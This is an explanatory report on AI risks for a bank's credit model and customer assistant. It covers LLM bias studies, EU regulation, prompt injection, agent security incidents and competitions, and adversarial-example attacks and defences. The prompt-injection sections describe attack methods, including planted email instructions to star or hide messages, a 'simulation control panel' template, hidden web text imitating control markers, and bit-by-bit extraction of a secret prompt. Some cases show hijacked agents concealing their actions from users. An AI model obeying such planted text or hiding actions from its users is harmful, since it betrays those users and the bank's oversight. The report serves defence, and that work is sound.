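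GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in a large field experiment on human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be chance, given how many models were tested. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected an earlier bias, which is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier bias comes from one model.

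*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. The estimates averaged 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, depending on the model and on whether it was told to act as a recruiter or a senior expert.

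But the versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. Women's résumés had words like "understanding" and men's had words like "technical", to imitate how women and men are often described. In a smaller test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions. The male name and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter and in one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The wording explained the rest, so the headline figure overstates how much the models respond to gender itself.

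A model could choose women for interviews more readily than men and still suggest lower pay for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

The test closest to the bank's situation, by Agarwal and colleagues, used real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. They presented each of 8,373 applications twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, where minority residents were concentrated, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. Four small open models approved or refused each loan and chose reasons from a standard list.

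Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications in their original form and 34.0% when the neighbourhood was changed to a White one. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but its reasons differed widely. When it refused both versions of an application from the same New York neighbourhoods, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White ones. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other" as a reason, and comparing approval rates alone would not have revealed this difference.

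These gaps are probably larger than a real lender would see. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage outright, which a lender could leave out. It also contained no credit score, so the models had less financial information and may have relied more on the neighbourhood.

Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference for Black names of any model in the hiring test and the largest bias against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage test. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, and the bank should test its assistant on the tasks it will handle. It could send the same request to waive an overdraft fee under different names and compare the decisions and explanations. It would also need to repeat the test when it changes models, especially as none of these three studies covers the strongest models now available.

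### Correcting bias before, during and after training

Before training, the bank can collect more data on poorly covered groups or give some records more weight. One method chooses weights that remove the link between group and default. In the bank's experiment, 700 of the 2,000 applicants defaulted, so each group would have had 350 defaulters if default were unrelated to group. Group A had 500, so each gets a weight of 350/500 = 0.7. Group B's 200 defaulters each get 1.75. Good payers get 1.3 in A and about 0.81 in B. Reweighting this way makes sense if the records exaggerate group A's risk, but if they are accurate, it trains the model to underestimate that risk.

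During training, the bank can add a term to the penalty that the model minimises:

total penalty = prediction penalty + λ × gap between the groups

The gap could be the difference in average score between good payers in A and in B. With λ = 0 the model trains as before, and a larger λ makes it give up more accuracy to close the gap. Another technique trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output, and adjusts the first until the second can no longer do so. ISO/IEC lists methods of both kinds. With either kind, someone still has to choose a fairness measure and decide how much to shrink the gap.

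After training, the bank can use a different cutoff for each group. Suppose it wants to refuse only 5% of good payers in group A, as it does in group B, while keeping 80% of its refusals in A correct. By Chouldechova's formula, it could then refuse only 20% of A's defaulters. It would refuse 125 people, of whom 100 would default. Compared with the original model, 75 more good payers would get loans, but so would 300 more defaulters. At a profit of $1,000 per good loan and a loss of $4,000 per default, the bank would gain $75,000 and lose $1.2 million. The defaulters would also have debts they couldn't pay and damaged credit records.

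Separate cutoffs also mean that two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group, which discrimination law may forbid. Better information, where available, is a remedy with fewer drawbacks. For example, records of rent payments might reduce both kinds of error by helping the model tell good payers in group A from defaulters.

The easiest way to correct bias in a language model is to instruct it to be fair, but this is unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but slightly increased Qwen2.5-7B's. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1. A general reminder of anti-discrimination law raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 6.8, and made it more likely to give "Other" as the reason for refusing people in minority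 neighbourhoods. The researchers didn't use the message format on which the models had been trained, which may have weakened the instructions. But Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks with a similar result. Simple anti-bias prompts failed once the researchers added realistic context, with gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

### What the EU AI Act and the ISO/IEC documents require

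The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score individuals' creditworthiness. These duties will apply to the bank's credit model from 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The customer assistant would not normally be high-risk if it only answers questions and sends statements.

Article 10 of the Act governs the data used to develop high-risk systems. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and must identify gaps in the data. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system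 will be used. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use counts as the provider. Article 10 names no fairness measure and sets no numerical limit, so it doesn't determine whether the bank's 20% and 5% would be acceptable.

To compare ethnic groups, the bank needs to know who belongs to them, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of such information. It gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, though not to gender or age. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the AI Act's original exception for detecting bias with a broader one, Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may use specially protected data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and if it meets six conditions:

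- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- There are technical limits on re-use, and strong security and privacy measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
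- The provider records why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The fourth condition seems to prevent a bank from giving the raw data to an outside auditor.

Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems built by others, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. The bank could therefore rely on the article to test its assistant, but the article does not require it to do so. The legislators extended the permission because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in systems outside the high-risk class.

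EU data-protection authorities listed the extension among their concerns about the proposal, according to Mondaq, and the European Disability Forum's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) called it problematic. A file of customers' ethnicity or disabilities can leak or be used for another purpose. But without such a file, a bank may never find out that its model treats these groups unfairly.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) describes ways to measure bias, and a 2024 ISO/IEC specification covers what to do about it. The specification's final draft requires an organisation to set its tolerances before it evaluates a system, express limits on outputs as numbers, and justify its choice of measure. If a system is less accurate for some groups, the organisation must disclose and explain the difference. It must test the whole system as well as the model, and keep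 checking after launch that its corrections work.

The draft also deals with credit scoring directly. A bank can leave gender out of the model's inputs but keep it alongside the training records to test for bias. Like Article 10, the draft lets the organisation choose how to measure bias and how much to tolerate. An auditor could check that the bank set a limit in advance and met it, but that limit might be generous.

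*Standardised bias?*, an analysis of Europe's standards bodies, points out that neither document is a full standard. A European standard on bias for the AI Act is still in preparation. The entry for *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026.

### Whether bias belongs in a security or risk framework

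Some risk lists that a bank might consult include bias and others omit it, and there are reasonable arguments for both. One argument for including it is that wrongly refusing an applicant has a likelihood and a consequence, like any other harmful event, and a bank that leaves it off its risk register may have nobody responsible for it. Bias and security also share some causes and controls. A record of where the training data came from helps staff find tampered entries as well as groups that are missing, and an attacker could poison the data to make the model refuse a certain group. ISO and IEC use the language of security when they describe their 2021 document as addressing "bias-related vulnerabilities".

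Security specialists can reply that most bias involves no attacker. Passwords, filters and access limits won't correct a bad definition of default, and a security team isn't especially qualified to choose between equalised odds and predictive parity. If its list also has to cover fairness, the team may do both jobs badly. Europe's standards bodies have separated the subjects, with one draft for bias and another, SIST's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), for security.

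Treating bias as a risk at all is also open to objection. Risk management weighs expected losses against the cost of controls, so a bank could tolerate discrimination if compensating people is cheaper than building a better model. But people have a right not to be discriminated against, regardless of the cost to the bank. A framework that includes bias can also become a political target, because the choice of a fairness measure is partly political. The US government has told NIST to remove diversity language from its risk-management framework.

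The objection about rights is a good reason to set limits that no saving can override, but a risk framework can include them. The EU's draft standard on AI risk management, described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Bias therefore fits in a general risk framework, where the people responsible for lending and compliance can decide what to tolerate. A security framework needs to cover bias only where someone might deliberately cause or exploit it.

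## Attack surface and prompt injection

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into it or get something out. The bank's credit model has a small attack surface that rarely changes, while the customer assistant's is much larger and grows whenever someone connects the assistant to another tool or source of text.

### Mapping an attack surface

An analyst can map the credit model's attack surface in five steps:

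1. List the assets, which are the things an attacker might want to steal, change or disable. Here they are the loan records, the model's weights, the cutoff and the lending decisions.
2. Draw the data flows. The applicant's form and a credit bureau's report go into the model, the score goes to the loan software, and a decision goes to the applicant. Repayment records go into the next round of training.
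3. Mark where trust changes, which happens wherever the bank relies on something that an outsider wrote. The form and the bureau's report both cross such a line.
4. List the entry and exit points. Data enters through the form, the report, the repayment records and the message that carries the score. It leaves through the decision letter and through reports on the model's performance.
5. Ask what an attacker gains at each point. A false income on the form might win one loan. Altered repayment records might win loans for a whole class of applicants, but only after the bank retrains the model.

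The assistant's assets include account records, mail server credentials, the bank's instructions to the model and the computing time the bank pays for. With only a chat window, the assistant would have one main entry point while in use, but documents, email, memory and tools add six more.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Any customer | Information or actions to which that customer has no right |
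| Incoming email | Anyone | Use of the assistant's access to records and email |
| Attachments and linked web pages | Anyone who can get the assistant to open them | The same, through text that a human reader may not see |
| Searchable bank documents | Employees and suppliers | Influence over every conversation that draws on the document |
| Account records | Anyone who sends a payment with a message | Instructions that arrive inside the bank's own data |
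| Long-term memory | Anyone whose words the assistant has stored | Influence that outlasts the conversation |
| Tool descriptions and results | Companies that supply the tools | Influence over when and how the model uses a tool |

Account records are an easily overlooked route for prompt injection. Anyone who knows a customer's account number can deposit one cent with a short message attached. The bank's accounting software stores and prints that message without interpreting it, but the assistant's model processes it with the rest of its input.

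Data leaves the assistant through replies, outgoing emails, tool requests, memory entries and logs, sometimes in ways that are not obvious. For example, if the chat window loads images automatically, the model can output an image address that contains an account number, and the customer's browser will send the number to whoever owns that address.

A thief needs a route from an entry point to an asset and on to an exit, so the bank can look for the easiest place to block each route. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security company NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) recommended treating the model itself as a possible attacker and denying it anything an attacker shouldn't have. Strictly applied, this rule would leave an assistant that reads email from strangers with almost no access. It is still a good starting point because the bank then has to justify each exception.

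### Why language models confuse data with instructions

Databases had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and a badly written website would pass it to the database, which ran it. Programmers now prevent this by sending the website's command separately from the user's input, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

Language models have no equivalent. The assistant's software joins the bank's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation and any retrieved text into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the next token from the whole sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize some parts over others. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the prioritization is a learned tendency with exceptions that nobody can list in advance.

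Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not settle what the assistant should do. A customer's email asking for last month's statement is data, but the bank wants the assistant to fulfil the request. Whether the assistant should act on a sentence depends on who wrote it and what that person is entitled to, and the assistant can't determine either from the wording alone.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant. A bank customer might tell the assistant that the bank's rules no longer apply and ask for someone else's balance. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the assistant will read while working for someone else. Some researchers use "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) does this, and uses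 "jailbreak" for a user's attempt to get around a model's safeguards.

As a harmless example of indirect injection, suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message is a newsletter about office plants, with an instruction near the bottom for any automated assistant to star the message before continuing.

1. The software sends the model the bank's instructions, the tool descriptions and the employee's request.
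2. The model outputs a request to fetch the new messages. The software fetches them and adds their text to the model's input.
3. The model computes its next output from all of this, including the line about the star. Its training contained many instructions followed by compliance, so it may output a request to star the newsletter instead of starting the summary.
4. The software checks that the request is in the right format and that the assistant may star messages. Both checks pass, and it adds the star.
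5. The model writes an accurate summary that doesn't mention the star, and the employee notices nothing.

The software made only a change that the assistant had permission to make, and nobody broke into anything. If the line had been a request for a customer's statement instead of a star, the same steps could have ended in a theft.

### Excessive agency and exposed context

The harm an injection can do depends on the assistant's access, so excessive agency makes every injection more dangerous. The bank's assistant would have too many functions if its email tool could also delete messages, and too many permissions if its database password gave it access to every customer's account. It would have too much autonomy if it could email a statement to a new address without anyone's approval.

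Excess permissions for a model can also let attackers bypass access controls elsewhere in an application. In one of nccdavid's scenarios, a financial application limits each user to their own records, but its language model can read several users' records to compare them. An attacker who can't get another user's records directly may be able to get them by asking the model.

According to SC Media, OWASP's guidance on hidden context exposure advises developers to assume that people will discover the model's instructions and tool descriptions, to keep passwords out of this text, and never to rely on it alone to control who may do what. An instruction such as "only discuss the customer's own account" therefore cannot replace database permissions that block access to other accounts.

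Blocking replies that contain a secret doesn't reliably protect it. nccdavid describes a system that only labels jokes "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker submits a joke with an instruction to answer "funny" if the first letter of the hidden prompt falls between A and M. Each answer halves the possibilities, so a six-digit code would take at most 20 questions if the model answered correctly every time. Models make mistakes, but the attacker can repeat a question and take the most common answer.

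Tool descriptions also help attackers plan indirect attacks. An attacker who knows the exact name of the bank's email tool and the information it requires can write a much more precise injection than one who has to guess.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications separates several problems that its list for language-model applications combines. The first entry, agent goal hijack, covers injections that change an agent's goal. The next two are tool misuse and the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. Others cover compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, and false information planted in an agent's memory. The remaining four are insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to others, people's misplaced trust in agents, and rogue agents that depart from their intended purpose. The bank has only one assistant, so the entries on communication and spreading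 failures matter less to it than those on tools, privileges and memory.

### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, which tested 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every job.

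Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. When participants tried to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants could choose their methods, so some of the gap may reflect which scenarios and models they attacked indirectly. But the gap is large enough that a bank should worry at least as much about the documents and emails its assistant receives as about the chat window.

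*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition that tested only indirect injection. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that concealed it. One scenario resembled the newsletter example, except that a fake marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

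Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their injections, and they knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. Success rates also varied widely between scenarios. The main results cover 37 of the 41 scenarios, and participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of those. At the model's average rate of 0.5%, 20 of 4,000 malicious emails sent to a bank would succeed, but the true number could be near zero or far higher, depending on how closely the bank's assistant resembled one of those 13 scenarios.

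Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One template told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and with small changes it succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

The rates from the two competitions aren't comparable, because their rules and models differed and only the 2025 rate was calculated per session. Replaying the same attacks on several models gives a better measure of progress. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

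Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether a stronger attacker could still succeed. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated subjects, such as tutoring and health records. The user's task needs only one set of tools, and the attacker tries to trigger a specific action with the other. Most of these actions are harmless, so a model can't resist the attacks by recognising dangerous requests. An attack counts as a success only if the agent calls the tool the attacker was targeting, with almost exactly the intended details.

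The attacker was a group of AI agents divided into teams, each with its own strategy. The agents tried injections, saw how the target responded, and shared notes and their best attempts. The strongest versions of this attacker reliably got injections past models that had looked robust in earlier tests, and every target became less resistant as the attacking models became more capable. The researchers had switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, so the result applies to the models alone, not to Google's finished products.

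The open-weight models in the test, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had very low resistance to attack. This is a concern for the bank because its assistant is also based on a downloadable model, which attackers can practise on in private.

Longer tasks give an agent more text to read, and attackers can hide instructions in that text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, with instructions hidden in files, file names and the output of commands. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average includes some small and old models, so it probably overstates the risk from the best current ones. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time. When an attack fails, the agent usually carries on with its task, so the user may get no warning.

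A customer comparing suppliers should also check how the attacks in each test were chosen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test that replayed 85 real agent sessions with injections from an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against Claude models. The report warns that comparisons with other models need caution. An attacker trained against one company's models may make another company's models look safer than they are.

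### OpenClaw and the Binance theft

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands, change files and send messages on its user's behalf without continuous supervision. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four security incidents involving it. Security researchers carried out all four, so the incidents show that such attacks were possible but not how often criminals used them.

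In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services and could get full control of the agent's isolated environment by typing requests into the chat. The second case involved a poisoned add-on, which is a supply-chain risk. In the third, one click on a malicious link let an attacker change the agent's settings, turn off the requirement for user confirmation and run commands on the user's computer. This attack relied mainly on ordinary web flaws.

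The fourth was an indirect prompt injection by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer. Their web page contained hidden text that imitated the special markers OpenClaw used to control its model. When the agent read the page, the model requested a tool that could run any command. The resulting script gave the attacker lasting control by adding instructions to the agent's future prompts that made it take further orders from a remote server.

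MITRE also identified design choices that made such attacks worse. OpenClaw stored text from websites, users and add-ons in the same memory without recording how much to trust each source. The same agent that read untrusted text could also delete files and send data out without approval. The bank's assistant would have the same weaknesses if it saved sentences from strangers' emails to memory and later used them while it had access to account records.

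The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.3 billion in a theft in October 2026. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korean hackers, but North Korea denies involvement. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's account. In September, a software engineer downloaded malicious code as an assignment for a fake job interview. On 20 October, the attackers used the engineer's computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it took over the computers of two engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets. One of those computers held a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used that credential to run the script that started the theft.

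Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model". The published sequence of events supports this, since fake recruiters, malicious downloads and stolen credentials all predate language models. Tighter limits on the stolen credential might have stopped the theft.

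The AI tool could still have been crucial, because the attackers used it to get from an engineer who lacked the necessary access to two who worked on the wallets. Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) explains how they did this or mentions prompt injection. The attackers may not have needed an injection. If a tool accepts requests from an employee's computer, someone who controls that computer can make requests as the employee. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests access was at least part of the problem.

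### Defences and what they cost

Filters check text for signs of an injection before the model reads it. They are easy to add to an existing system, but they miss some attacks and block some legitimate messages. Suppose that 10 of the bank's 10,000 daily messages contain an injection, and that a filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. It would stop nine of the ten attacks and block about 100 legitimate messages. Filters designed to catch harmful chat are also poorly suited to text hidden in files. When Nguyen and colleagues tried such filters on a set of especially vulnerable cases, about 44% of attacks still succeeded. Attackers usually do better if they can practise against a filter.

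Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, which probably explains much of recent models' improved resistance to prompt injection. A bank can also tell its assistant that nothing in an email is a command. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, stronger instructions of this kind cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but made some models worse at their real tasks. A model that ignores too much would disregard useful text, such as a note in a customer's file asking the bank to phone only after six.

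Neither method is guaranteed to work, so the bank should also limit what a successful injection can do. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its current task requires. Once a customer has logged in, the database can block access to anyone else's records during that conversation, regardless of the model's output. This restriction would also block some legitimate requests. For example, the assistant could no longer help a customer who manages an elderly parent's account unless the bank built a separate way to check that authority.

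Limited permissions are one part of what *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) calls "bounded deployment", along with isolation from other systems, a way to undo changes, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. The bank can't take back a statement it has emailed to a thief, so it is sensible to require approval for emails to new addresses.

Approval takes time and attention. If 300 of the bank's 10,000 daily messages led to such an email and each check took two minutes, employees would spend ten hours a day on them. Almost every request would be legitimate, and people who approve hundreds of legitimate requests tend to stop reading them closely. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and attachment, taken directly from the request, because a hijacked model could describe them falsely. As the OpenClaw case shows, the setting that requires approval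 also has to be stored where neither the agent nor its attackers can change it.

The strongest protection comes from designs that stop untrusted text from influencing which actions an agent takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced one such design, CaMeL. One model receives the user's request but none of the retrieved text, and writes a short program that sets the steps in advance. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break the owner's rules.

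Suppose an employee asks such a system to send a customer the statement requested in an email. The program looks up the customer, uses the second model to extract the month from the email, fetches that month's statement and sends it to the address on file. An injection in the email could make the second model return the wrong month, but it couldn't add a step or change the recipient, because the program fixed both before either model read the email.

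In a standard test of agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL also requires someone to write and maintain the rules about which information may go where. Its guarantees cover only actions, so an injection can still make a summary false.

The design also handles open-ended requests poorly. "Deal with whatever this customer wants" can't become a fixed program until something has read the email. The bank could instead have the second model choose from a short menu, such as a statement request, a change of address or "other", and let ordinary software handle each choice with its own checks. An attacker could still make the model choose the wrong option but couldn't add a new one. However, the assistant would be much less flexible, and employees would have to handle everything under "other".

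## Evasion by manipulated inputs

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to make a model produce an error. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Unlike prompt injection, which works only on models that follow written instructions, evasion can also fool other models, such as those used for credit scoring. Researchers demonstrated evasion against spam filters in 2004 and against neural networks that recognise images in 2013.

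### Finding the most damaging change

As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues describe it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original input, y is the right answer, θ is the model's weights, and L is the penalty for being wrong, such as the −ln p that the bank used in training. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually allow any edit that changes each pixel value by at most a small limit ε, so that a person would still recognise the picture.

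With white-box access, an attacker can calculate how the penalty responds to each input feature. This response is the gradient ∇L. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Every feature moves by the full ε, up if that raises the penalty and down if it doesn't.

A model like the bank's might have 1,000 input features and weights with an average size of 0.1. For one input, the weighted sum z is −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. An attacker moves each feature by 0.01 in whichever direction raises z. The total shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0, so z becomes 0.5 and the probability becomes 0.62. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift z by only about 0.03.

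Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When the one-step attack was allowed to change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, the model misclassified 99% of the altered images, although people could still read the digits.

The bank's credit model has only a dozen inputs, so the same tiny changes would shift z by about 0.012. An applicant has to change an input substantially to get a different decision, for example by overstating their income. But the change doesn't need to be invisible, because the bank has no true version of the form to compare it with. The bank can shrink the set S by checking payslips and getting debt figures from the credit bureau instead of the applicant.

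In a neural network the penalty doesn't rise in a straight line, so one large step can miss the worst point. The repeated form of the attack, called projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α × sign(∇L)]

The symbol Π means that any feature beyond the limit is moved back to it. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and ended with similar penalties almost every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, which is useful for testing but is not a proof.

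Researchers disagree about why neural networks are so easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the effect in the 1,000-feature example, arguing that networks behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the networks' outputs were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack's success is therefore poor evidence for the explanation that inspired it. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility in NIST's attack catalogue, which is that models may rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people don't perceive.

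### Attacking a model from outside

Black-box attackers can estimate the gradient if the system returns exact scores. If it returns only a decision, they can search for the boundary between two answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Another approach needs few or no queries. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, uses full access to it to design an attack, and then applies that attack to the target. This often succeeds because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for 800 of the 1,000 features. The attack pushes 800 features the right way and 200 the wrong way, for a net shift of 0.01 × 0.1 × 600 = 0.6. This raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.52, still enough to cross a cutoff of 0.5. Keeping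 a model's weights secret is therefore a weak defence, particularly if the model started from a public one.

Criminals seem to use cruder methods than researchers do. In one case in the NIST catalogue, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating gradients. The sample could have missed better attacks, since a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Most of these changes are much larger than the limits researchers use.

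### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which attacks the model while it learns:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch, the training program first finds input changes that increase the model's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

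Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model on one-step attacks, which cut its error rate under those attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a model that resists one attack may fail against a stronger one, so researchers now compare models using standard sets of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models designed to resist attacks with ordinary ones, using results from a public leaderboard that tests each model with four attacks. The table gives the most robust model on each of three image benchmarks.

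| Benchmark | Limit per pixel value | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often also have better designs. When Bunzel compared models with the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later progress.

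Accuracy under attack also depends on which attack is used. In measurements from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet model classified 48.4% of images correctly under a repeated gradient attack but 42.4% under the leaderboard's set of four attacks. A perfect score may be impossible on these benchmarks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found signs of an accuracy ceiling on CIFAR-10, and people couldn't correctly classify many of the altered images that the paper's best model got wrong.

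Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a company is choosing between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, and every attack succeeds against the ordinary one. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as any other error, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. The same figures should therefore lead to different choices for a photo album and for a face check that protects bank accounts.

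### Certified robustness

Testing can only show that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. Formal verification can provide one by analysing the network, but large networks require too much computation.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works with a classifier of any size. The program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, the certified radius is:

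R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). If the noise σ is 0.5 and the top-class probability pA is 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The method works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. Even for the worst possible model, which has a flat decision boundary directly across the attacker's path, the top answer keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the input by R.

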